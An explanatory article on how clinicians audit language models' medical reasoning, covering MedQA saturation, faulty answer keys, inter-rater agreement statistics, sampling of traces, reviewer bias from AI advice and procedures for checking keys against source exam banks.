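# How clinicians review the medical reasoning of language models: checking answer keys, separating decisions and confirming errors

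## Why a correct answer does not settle whether the reasoning is sound

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and write replies to prompts. They now pass medical licensing examinations comfortably, and most can also write out the steps behind an answer. In a clinician review of medical reasoning, doctors read those steps and judge whether each one is sound, much as a senior doctor goes through a trainee's case. An examination mark depends only on which option the model chose, but a doctor or patient who relies on the model may act on anything in the explanation.

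Clinicians usually review a model's answer to an examination question. The question includes a vignette, which is a short written description of a patient, and several answer options. An answer key lists the option that the examiners regard as correct. The model chooses an option and writes a reasoning trace, which sets out the steps leading to that choice and which many papers call the chain of thought. A step is usually one sentence or one inference, and reviewers number the steps so that they can fault one without rejecting the rest.

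*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) includes a typical question. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days, and he recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells, but the urine culture is negative. The options for the cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium, and the answer key gives *Chlamydia*. Sound reasoning would link the white cells to an inflamed urethra and the unprotected sex to a sexually transmitted infection. It would also explain that the culture is negative because *Chlamydia* does not grow on the plates laboratories routinely use for urine.

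Reviewers can judge only what the model wrote. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, warn that a plausible written explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. For a step to be sound, they require it to be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. It need not follow with logical certainty, because clinical inference is often probabilistic.

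### MedQA and its saturation

The question about the young man comes from MedQA, for years the usual benchmark in this field. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key or scoring rules, which researchers use to compare models. Jin and colleagues collected MedQA's questions from real and mock medical board exams freely available online. The English part follows the style of the US licensing exam and has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of which form the test set. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The best method in 2020 scored 36.7%.

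Six years later the leading models had almost no room left to improve on *MedQA*. On the leaderboard that the testing company Vals AI last updated in April 2026, OpenAI's o1 is first with 96.52%, ahead of GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.37%. First and tenth place are only 0.64 of a percentage point apart. Vals AI used 2,000 questions drawn at random from MedQA, not the official test set. With a sample of that size, a score of 96% has a margin of roughly 0.9 of a point either way, so the order at the top means very little. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

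High scores also leave few mistakes to learn from. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, ran o1 on the 1,273 test questions, and it missed 63. Some of those questions were faulty, which left 37 confirmed failures. A reviewer who read only the traces behind those failures would never see the reasoning behind the 1,210 answers marked correct.

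### Four combinations, and a faulty key

*Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, distinguishes the outcome of reasoning from the logic that leads to it, and criticizes most work in the field for focusing only on the outcome. The outcome and the logic can each be good or bad independently, so there are four combinations.

People hope a high score means that the model reached correct answers through sound reasoning. A wrong answer with unsound reasoning is fairly simple to deal with, because a reader who knows the medicine can usually find where the trace first goes wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two explanations for the same question, one from a smaller Qwen model and one from a larger one. Both are fluent, confident and equally long. They differ on one anatomical fact, which decides the answer, and a reader cannot tell from the prose which model has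 it wrong.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a correct answer came from unsound reasoning. For example, a model could pick *Chlamydia* for the young man but explain the negative culture by calling *Chlamydia* a virus. It would get full marks, but a doctor who believed the explanation might withhold the antibiotic that cures the infection. Under the rubric of Jiang and colleagues, this reasoning should score poorly despite the correct answer.

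How often this happens is harder to establish. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) took 108 questions from the Spanish residency examination and asked four small open models for a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Another language model compared the reasons with commentary that physicians had published. Depending on the model, between 13% and 38% of the correct answers came with a clinically unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. In one question, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease develops clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, correctly chose lung cancer but rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the ground that it does not usually cause clubbing, when in fact it is a classic cause. The models' confidence was about as high for answers with unsound reasons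 as for soundly reasoned ones, so it did not help to identify the errors.

Those percentages are probably too high. No physician checked the grading model, and on one question it marked a correct reason as wrong for three of the four models. The four models were also small and answered without extended reasoning, so the rates do not apply to the strongest systems. But Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4V, a larger OpenAI model that accepts images, gave flawed rationales for over a third of the medical image questions it answered correctly.

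Another approach is to compare the reasoning in responses that reach the same correct answer. *MedGuideX* (2026) compares its own model with GPT-5.0 on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly. Two practising physicians read 20 cases each, without knowing which model had written which response, and saw differences in the quality of the reasoning. This is good evidence that such differences exist, but it doesn't reliably show how large they are, because the comparison used only two readers and 30 cases and the developers of one model ran it.

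Models can rank differently on reasoning than on accuracy. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on 500 hard questions. Medical experts counted the steps each question required and the share of those steps that appeared in the model's trace. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%. MedGemma-27B answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly but had the best reasoning score, 0.759 out of 1. The scoring method may explain part of this difference, because it gives credit for each required step and subtracts nothing for false ones. A long trace that covers everything relevant therefore scores well even if it picks the wrong option.

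A wrong answer can also follow reasoning that is sound or mostly sound. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* reports a case about flushing caused by niacin, a vitamin that doctors have used to lower blood fats. The physician who reviewed the trace found the diagnostic reasoning sound and only the final choice of treatment wrong. Under the answer key, that trace scores zero, the same as one that went wrong in its first line.

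If every step is sound and the key is right, a model should very rarely give a wrong answer, perhaps through a slip in writing down the letter. So when a clinician finds no fault in the reasoning behind an answer marked wrong, they have reason to suspect the key. With a faulty key, a model loses the mark for reasoning correctly and earns it for making the same mistake as the examiners.

A review therefore has three steps. The reviewers first check the reference answer, because every later judgment of right or wrong depends on it. They then divide the trace into decisions, the points where a clinician must commit to something, such as a diagnosis, a test, a treatment or a discharge. A single verdict on the niacin trace would have hidden either the good diagnosis or the bad treatment. Finally, additional reviewers confirm the suspected errors, because doctors can disagree about whether a decision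 is an error or accepted practice.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Confirming errors requires a measure of how much reviewers agree. Raw agreement, the share of items that two reviewers label the same way, is simple to understand but can easily be inflated. Two reviewers who label nearly every step as sound will agree on nearly every step, even if they haven't read the reasoning.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

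kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each used every label as many times as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 0 when they agree no more often than that and 1 when they always agree.

In an invented example, two reviewers label the same 100 steps as sound or faulty. Each flags 10 steps as faulty, and 5 of those are the same. Both pass 85 steps, so they agree on 5 + 85 = 90 steps, a raw agreement of 90%. By chance, both would flag a given step with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the probability of chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

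If each reviewer instead flags 50 steps, and 45 of those are the same, they again agree on 90 steps. But chance agreement is now only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, nearly double its previous value.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative for situations like the first. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) gives the formula, which is the same as kappa's except that chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two reviewers flag. When each reviewer flags 10 items, q is 0.10 and chance agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. When each flags 50, AC1 and kappa are both 0.80. AC1 can also conceal problems, as two more invented cases show.

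| Flags among 100 steps | Shared flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by each reviewer | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 50 by each reviewer | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 by each reviewer, placed at random | 1 (expected) | 82% | 0 | 0.78 |
| 10 by one reviewer, none by the other | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0.89 |

The same pattern occurs in real patients. Wongpakaran and colleagues had pairs of raters diagnose personality disorders. One pair agreed about antisocial personality disorder in 17 of 19 patients, with a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.87. In another pair, one rater diagnosed dependent personality disorder in one of ten patients and the other in none, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues recommend using AC1, or at least reporting it beside kappa.

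Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox, and it matters here because errors in a strong model's reasoning are rare. When nearly all steps are sound, chance agreement is close to 1 and kappa depends mostly on the few remaining steps. If the reviewers in the first case had shared 7 flags instead of 5, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.67. Still, the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which steps to flag. Between them, those reviewers flagged 15 different steps and agreed on only 5, compared with 45 of 55 in the second case. That difference is serious for anyone who wants a dependable list of errors, and an AC1 of 0.88 does not show it.

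Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, conclude that kappa values from different studies can be compared only broadly, and suggest reporting two or more measures. The usual verbal labels also call for caution. Landis and Koch called kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. Geijer and colleagues add that the labels do not apply to AC1. The counts of shared and unshared flags are more useful than any of these coefficients alone.

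In some reviews, clinicians give scores, such as 1 to 5 for the quality of a whole trace. The usual measure of their agreement is then the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the traces. The rest comes from the reviewers and from noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, regard a value below 0.5 as plainly poor and report that many researchers take 0.8 or 0.9 as good, though what is good enough depends on the use.

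The ICC has several versions, and a value is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Suppose one reviewer scores four traces 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The consistency version ignores the constant gap and gives 1. The absolute-agreement version counts the gap as unwanted variation and gives 0.77. An ICC can also refer to a single reviewer's scores or to the average of several reviewers' scores, and averaging usually raises it. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the material. If all the traces are about equally good, there is little real variation between them, and the ICC can be low even when the reviewers never differ by more than a point.

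## Choosing the cases, the reviewers and what the reviewers may see

Before recruiting anyone, the organisers of a review should write down the claim they want it to support, because this determines which traces the clinicians need to read. A collection of a model's mistakes is enough to show what kinds of mistake it makes. Estimating how often its reasoning is unsound requires traces chosen at random, including traces behind correct answers. Showing that it almost never makes a dangerous error requires a very large random sample, often larger than clinicians can read.

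### Which traces to review

Reviewing only the wrong answers takes the least work. If a model scores 95%, reviewers read only a twentieth of its answers. This approach also tends to turn up faulty answer keys. Siam, Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, gave four models 376 sample questions and classified only the incorrect responses. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, also limited their expert review to questions the models got wrong.

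But it misses any bad reasoning behind right answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones, meaning the reasons the model gave had less influence on its answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be medically sound, so this is only indirect evidence of bad medical reasoning.

Reviewing only wrong answers also shows what share of the errors each kind makes up, but not how often each kind occurs across all questions. Hou and colleagues' experts attributed 62.4% of GPT-5's errors and 59.9% of GPT-4o's to faulty reasoning. These shares are similar, but GPT-5 answered more of the questions correctly and so made fewer errors of every common kind.

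A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often errors occur, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the probability that n randomly chosen traces contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. If clinicians find no serious errors in 100 randomly chosen traces, the true rate could still be about 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 traces with no serious errors, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after finding none in 100 traces is about 6%.

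Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested models on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Even at 2.9%, a random sample of 100 cases would contain no such error about one time in twenty. Wu and colleagues argue that reviewing samples of output cannot systematically detect rare, severe failures. They had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions in advance so that any new model could be scored against the same ratings. This makes it practical to test many models on many cases, but it scores only the recommended actions, not the reasoning behind them.

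A stratified sample is usually the best compromise. The organisers divide the traces into groups, such as those with answers marked correct and those with answers marked wrong, and sample each group at random, at a rate they fix beforehand. They can then review a large share of the answers marked wrong and still estimate the overall rate of unsound traces, by weighting each trace by one over its probability of selection. Suppose clinicians review all 63 of o1's MedQA answers that were marked wrong against the key, and a random tenth of those marked correct. The counts of unsound traces below are invented.

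| Answers | Traces | Reviewed | Unsound among those reviewed | Estimated unsound in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 63 | 63 | 50 | 50 |
| Marked correct | 1,210 | 121 | 6 | 60 |
| All | 1,273 | 184 | 56 | 110 |

The estimated rate is 110 / 1,273, or 8.6%. Ignoring the weights would give 56 / 184, or 30%. In this example more than half of the unsound traces accompany correct answers, although the reviewers saw only six of those. Because six is so few, the 95% interval for the share of unsound traces among the correct answers is wide, from about 2% to 10%. Reviewing more of the correct answers would narrow it.

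This calculation is impossible without known selection probabilities. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians review 35 cases from a model for maternal and child health. An automatic grader had marked the model wrong in 25 of the 35, but right in 78% of all 434 cases. One clinician thought the model had repeated itself needlessly in 15 of the reviewed cases, and the other thought so in 12. These counts, which Adewuyi and colleagues present as a description of the selected cases, should not be read as rates for the model.

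### Who counts as an expert

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. Siam and colleagues had seven people label the models' errors. The four they called health domain experts worked in public health, biomedical science or health informatics, and each had done postgraduate research for more than three years. The other three specialised in computer science and AI evaluation. Nobody had to be a practising clinician. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.85, but people who share a gap in their knowledge can agree on the same mistake. Hou and colleagues describe their reviewers only as four medical experts. Wu and colleagues used 29 board-certified physicians, of whom 23 were specialists or subspecialists.

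The right specialty for a reviewer depends on the cases. A licensing exam tests what every new doctor should know, so a good generalist can judge most of its questions. A generalist had already found Wu and colleagues' cases hard enough to refer, so specialists are the natural judges of those.

Senior reviewers are less easily misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they are still often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

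Reviewers should also be independent of the model's developers, who have a stake in the result and may recognise their own model's style. When a review compares several models, hiding their names is an easy extra protection. This is a form of blinding, which means withholding information that could sway a reviewer's judgement. Hou and colleagues, for example, labelled GPT-5 and GPT-4o as Model A and Model B in random order.

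The reviewers' country of practice matters because guidelines, available drugs and referral habits differ between health systems. A British doctor may reject an answer that an American examiner considers standard, even if both are careful.

### Adversarial MedQA

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) ran into this problem. It is a group of five datasets in which experts have checked long solutions for errors. Its medical part, Adversarial MedQA, has 319 questions from MedQA. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that were hard for a GPT-4 model. By the answer key, the model got 64 right and 255 wrong, a score of 20%, which is what guessing would give on questions with five options. All the questions were text-only, and none had an answer on the first page of Google results.

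Two clinicians answered each question and evaluated the model's long answer, which usually discussed all five options. They could look things up online and see the model's answer, but not the answer key. If they thought the answer was wrong, they explained the flaws in the model's arguments for it and against the right option. If they thought the answer was right but poorly reasoned, they explained why.

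The first clinician, who reviewed all 319 questions, was an international medical resident who had passed the MRCP(UK), a British examination for physicians. This clinician's answers matched the key on 52.0% of questions. The second reviewer came from a pool of nine: seven doctors licensed in the UK, one finishing the UK licensing process, and an international surgical resident who had passed the US licensing exams. Each reviewer's agreement with the key ranged from 50.7% to 58.8%. The doctor still finishing UK licensing tied for the second-highest agreement, so seniority made no visible difference in this small group.

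On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer. Recchia and colleagues offer three possible explanations: both clinicians got a difficult question wrong, the key was wrong, or the clinicians followed UK practice while the key followed US practice. The researchers could not tell which applied, so they flagged the 97 questions as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222.

In the published figures, the first clinician's answer differed from the key on 153 questions and the second reviewers' on 147. If those differences had been unrelated, both would have differed from the key on about 71 questions, whereas both did on 97. Something about particular questions therefore led both reviewers away from the key, but this would happen under any of the three explanations.

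If UK training were the main reason for disagreement with the key, the surgical resident, the only second reviewer with US qualifications, should have matched the key more often than the others. The resident matched it on 57.1% of questions, within the range of the UK doctors. This is a weak test of the explanation based on national practice, because the resident's result covers only 35 questions and has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

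A faulty key is more likely in these 97 cases than in MedQA as a whole, because Recchia and colleagues deliberately selected questions the model had failed, and a correct answer counts as a failure when the key is wrong. The 97 cases therefore can't be used to estimate how many MedQA keys are faulty. To distinguish between the explanations, US-trained specialists would have to answer the questions independently and check the disputed ones against current guidelines.

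They would also have to answer without seeing the model's response, because it may have influenced the reviewers. The first clinician agreed with the model on about 201 of the 319 questions, but the key marked only 64 of the model's answers correct, so the clinician must have endorsed at least 137 answers that the key marked wrong. The clinician saw a fluent argument for each of these answers, which may have been persuasive. Some of the agreement may also be due to faulty keys or to wrong options that tempt both people and models.

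Recchia and colleagues told the reviewers, for the last 170 questions only, that the model did badly on this set and got just 20% right according to the answer key.

| Reviewer | Agreement with | First 149 questions | Last 170 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician | the model | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| First clinician | the key | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| Second reviewers, pooled | the model | 53.7% | 54.1% |
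| Second reviewers, pooled | the key | 53.7% | 54.1% |

The first clinician became more sceptical of the model and matched the key more often. Chance alone would produce a change as large as either one less than 4% of the time. The second reviewers hardly changed as a group, though individual changes could have cancelled out. The share of questions on which at least one clinician matched the key rose from 63.1% to 75.3%.

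This was not a randomised experiment, so the later questions may have been easier, or the first clinician may have improved with practice. Still, the result is a good reason to give all reviewers the same information from the start and to report exactly what they were told. A warning that the model is usually wrong may help reviewers find errors in a set of failures, but in a random sample from a strong model it would be false and could lead them to fault sound steps.

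Warnings do not always change behaviour. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong did not meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses. The students already gave ChatGPT's advice unusually little weight, so a warning could not reduce it much further.

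### How AI advice sways physicians

Several recent experiments show that AI advice can mislead qualified doctors. The doctors were diagnosing patients with AI help, not auditing a model's reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ in a review.

In a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians were each given six cases to diagnose. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained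 them, the loss in those cases was about twice the overall gap of 11.6 percentage points.

Supporting evidence can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with citations and could revise their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a citation supported the system, and in only 2 of the 25 where no citation seemed to. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support in a citation. Reviewers of reasoning face a similar risk, since a trace is a series of reasons for the model's answer.

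Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians against bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, even when visual explanations were added. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with 101 US radiologists. Those who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis without an explanation. Part of the advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not.

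Another of Spitzer and colleagues' results matters more for an audit. The correctness of the explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice, and they paid much more attention to whether the diagnosis was right. An auditor, however, has to notice a false step even when the diagnosis is correct.

How well an answer is written does not reliably show where those steps are. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians scored models' answers on rare cases from which clinicians had progressively removed important clues. With the most clues removed, the score for diagnostic precision fell to 0.453 out of 1, while GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.881 for communication. If reviewers score clarity at all, they should therefore score it separately from medical soundness.

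Doctors can also trust a model too little. In a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those with AI help often left out valuable recommendations the model had made. A reviewer with the same tendency would mark sound steps as errors.

### The order of disclosure

These results support showing reviewers the material in a fixed order:

1. The reviewer reads the case alone.
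2. The reviewer records an answer and the main reasons for it.
3. The reviewer reads the trace, without the model's name or any verdict on its answer, and marks the faulty steps.
4. The reviewer sees the answer key. Any changes after this point go into a separate record, so that the original judgements survive.

When doctors record their own answers before seeing the model's trace, the organisers can measure its influence by checking who changed their mind and in which direction. The trace can still influence these doctors, as it did the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Adversarial MedQA could not measure this influence because its reviewers had access to the model's answer while working out their own.

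There is only weak evidence that clinicians are more accurate when they answer before seeing the AI's opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first with clinicians who gave their own answer first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and the others 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they did better on final diagnoses and next steps. Showing the AI's opinion first may therefore be better for treating patients. An audit, however, needs an independent judgement to compare with the model's, even if that judgement is sometimes less accurate.

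One drawback of answering first is that reviewers may defend a wrong answer. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did not adopt the system's correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had started out wrong. A reviewer who does this could fault a sound reasoning trace, which is one reason to have a second clinician confirm each suspected error.

Reviewers see the answer key last because it reveals which traces should contain a mistake. Hou and colleagues gave their experts the reference answer along with the models' answers. Adewuyi and colleagues let both clinicians see the automatic grader's verdicts. One clinician disputed nine of the 35 verdicts and the other two, but neither disputed any of the ten that marked the model correct. Those ten verdicts may all have been right, but the clinicians may also have read less critically once they knew the model had passed. To check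 the key itself, reviewers need a separate two-stage procedure.

The organisers should also generate and save the trace before any clinician's opinion reaches the model. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, and these answers sometimes influenced the model even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model answered first.

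## Checking the answer key

Clinicians should check the answer key before anyone reviews a trace. They need to see the question, the options and the key, but not the model's answer. If possible, other clinicians should then review the traces, because those who checked the key already know the keyed answer.

### The procedure

Each clinician works through the first four steps alone. The organisers can do the fifth themselves.

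1. Answer the question without the key, selecting every acceptable option.
2. Record any missing information, such as an X-ray or a laboratory result, and whether having it could change the answer.
3. Look at the key.
4. Answer again, giving a reason for any change or for continuing to disagree with the key.
5. Find the question in the exam bank or book it came from, and compare its text, figures and answer with the benchmark's version.
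6. Check any disputed point against current guidelines, using those of the country whose exam it is.
7. Decide what to do with the question.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The question is complete and the clinicians accept only the key's answer | Keep it |
| The source or a current guideline supports a different text or answer | Correct it |
| Two or more answers remain defensible | Accept each of them |
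| Nobody can restore the missing information, or the question makes no sense | Drop it |

If the organisers correct the wording of a question, the model has to answer it again, because its saved trace responds to the old wording. If they correct only the key, reviewers can still use the saved trace.

A MedQA question that Liu and colleagues traced to its source shows how the steps work together. A three-month-old girl coughs, has little energy and seems to have difficulty breathing while feeding, but she has never turned blue. Her doctor hears a high-pitched murmur that lasts throughout each heart contraction and is loudest at the lower left edge of the breastbone. The candidate has to pick the abnormality associated with the most likely cause. The options are a deletion on chromosome 22 (22q11), a deletion on chromosome 7, exposure to lithium in the womb, and the mother's alcohol consumption.

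The murmur suggests a hole between the two lower chambers of the heart. Children with a 22q11 deletion, which causes DiGeorge syndrome, can be born with such a hole, and so can children with fetal alcohol syndrome. A careful clinician would select both options in step 1 and record nothing in step 2, since the text refers to no figure or test result. The key doesn't settle the choice between the two answers, because nothing in the case rules out either one.

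Step 5 resolves the problem because the exam bank has since added that the infant shows tetany, an involuntary muscle spasm, when someone takes her blood pressure. Tetany is a sign of low calcium, which is common in DiGeorge syndrome because the glands that regulate calcium are often underdeveloped. The corrected question has one answer, the 22q11 deletion. The organisers would adopt the new text and run the model again. A trace that gave careful reasons for alcohol based on the old text was defensible, and reviewers should not count it as an error.

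### The two-stage form used for Med-Gemini

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) had physicians relabel the whole MedQA test set with a form that covers the first four steps. They wanted to know how far faulty questions affected the score of Med-Gemini, a family of medical models from Google. At least three of the 18 primary care physicians they recruited in the United States independently reviewed each of the 1,273 questions.

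In the first stage, the physician saw the question with its four options and selected one or more, or none if none was appropriate. The physician then reported whether the question referred to missing information, and whether having it would change the answer. In the second stage, the physician saw the key's answer and could revise the selection.

Saab and colleagues withheld the answer key so that it would not bias the physicians' reports of missing information. Someone who knows the answer to a question about a missing heart tracing can easily find hints of it in the text and conclude that the tracing was unnecessary. But the physicians had to see the key before they could judge it, because a physician who picks another answer may just have forgotten a fact and may accept the key's answer on seeing it.

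Seeing the key raised the average overlap between any two physicians' selections from about 50% to about 75%. If Saab and colleagues had treated every first answer that differed from the key as evidence of a faulty key, they would have flagged a large share of the test set. Some physicians presumably recognised their own mistakes, while others may have deferred to the examiners. Saab and colleagues could not tell these two groups apart from the form, which is why step 4 above includes asking for a reason. If deference was common, the study undercounted faulty keys.

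Saab and colleagues tested for three faults separately:

- Information is missing if the physician reports in the first stage that the question refers to something absent.
- The key has a label error if the physician's final selection does not include the key's answer.
- The question is ambiguous if the final selection includes more than one option.

A physician who chooses the key's answer and one other has reported ambiguity but no label error. If both chosen options differ from the key's answer, the physician has reported ambiguity and a label error. Separating the tests is useful because each problem needs a different fix. The organisers have to restore a missing figure, correct a wrong key and accept several answers to an ambiguous question.

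Ambiguity was the hardest fault to judge. Most MedQA questions ask for the "best" or "most likely" option, and it is often unclear whether only one option fits. Saab and colleagues set aside the questions with other faults. On the remaining questions, physicians selected an average of 1.065 options before seeing the key and 1.119 afterwards. Some physicians apparently kept their own answer and added the key's.

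The physicians averaged 255 seconds per question, or at least 270 hours for the whole test set. Nobody told them to consult reference material or checked whether they did. A primary care physician working from memory will be unsure about some specialist questions, so the form is better for finding questions that need a closer look than for proving a key wrong.

### Majority and unanimous votes

Physicians often disagree about whether a question is faulty, so the number of exclusions depends on how the researchers combine their votes. For each question, Saab and colleagues drew a committee of three from the physicians who had reviewed it. They drew with replacement, so one physician could fill two or all three seats. In one version they excluded the question if all three votes were against it, and in a second version if at least two were. They repeated this 1,000 times and reported the average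 result and its standard deviation.

This technique, called bootstrapping, shows how much a result depends on which experts happened to take part. Saab and colleagues describe their use of it as an instance of a framework that Stutz and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), a study of dermatology. Under that framework, researchers score the model against many plausible versions of the answer key and report the spread of scores.

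Committees are drawn with replacement, so the same physician can fill more than one seat. When exactly three physicians have reviewed a question, the probability that a committee excludes it can be calculated from the number who reported a fault. For example, if two did, the probability that each of the three seats goes to one of them is (2/3)^3, or about 30%.

| Physicians reporting a fault | Excluded under unanimity | Excluded under majority |
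|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 4% | 26% |
| 2 of 3 | 30% | 74% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

So even the "unanimous" results include some questions the physicians disagreed on, and under majority voting, one dissenter is enough to exclude a question in about a quarter of cases.

Under unanimous voting, 3.8% of the questions (about 48) lacked information, 2.9% (about 37) had a label error and 0.7% (about 9) were ambiguous, which together make up 7.4% of the test set. Individual physicians' ratings matched the unanimous vote 94.0% of the time for missing information, 94.6% for ambiguity and 87.6% for label errors. These figures look high because they measure raw agreement and faults are rare. Agreement about label errors was only 74.6% on the questions that Med-Gemini had missed, where a reliable verdict on the key is most needed, compared with 88.8% on the rest.

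Excluding the questions with missing information or label errors raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% (standard deviation 0.2 points) under unanimous voting. Under majority voting, accuracy rose to 92.9% (standard deviation 0.38 points), but the committees discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. Most of the improvement came from excluding questions with label errors.

The majority result is less trustworthy than the unanimous one. If the committees discarded the full 20.9%, they removed about 266 questions, and the published accuracies imply that Med-Gemini had missed about 42 of those. That would put its error rate at about 16% on the discarded questions and 7% on the others. Either faulty or difficult questions would produce this pattern. Physicians who don't know the answer to a hard question may reject a correct key, and removing hard questions makes any model look better.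 Unanimity is therefore the safer rule for dropping a question, though a single dissenting vote is still a good reason to trace the question to its source.

### Tracing questions to their source

Liu and colleagues found the original of each of the 63 MedQA questions that o1 missed in one of three exam banks, Medbullets, AMBOSS or Lecturio. In 14 cases, the original included a figure that was needed to answer the question but is missing from MedQA. In another 12, the exam bank had since corrected an ambiguity, as with the infant's murmur. These 26 questions made up 41% of o1's apparent mistakes, and the other 37 are the confirmed failures.

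Some missing figures are obvious from the text. One question about a woman with breathlessness refers to her pressure-volume loop, a graph of pressure against volume in the heart, which MedQA does not include. In another question, the MedQA text does not mention the missing figure. A 43-year-old woman has had burning behind the breastbone for years, pain in her hands that is worse in winter, and a severe cough that she blames on smoking. The original question included a chest scan showing widespread scarring of the lungs, which suggests a disease that also damages the oesophagus. A physician filling in the Med-Gemini form would probably report nothing missing, since the form covers only information to which the question refers. The organisers should therefore trace as many questions as they can to their originals, including those to which the clinicians did not object.

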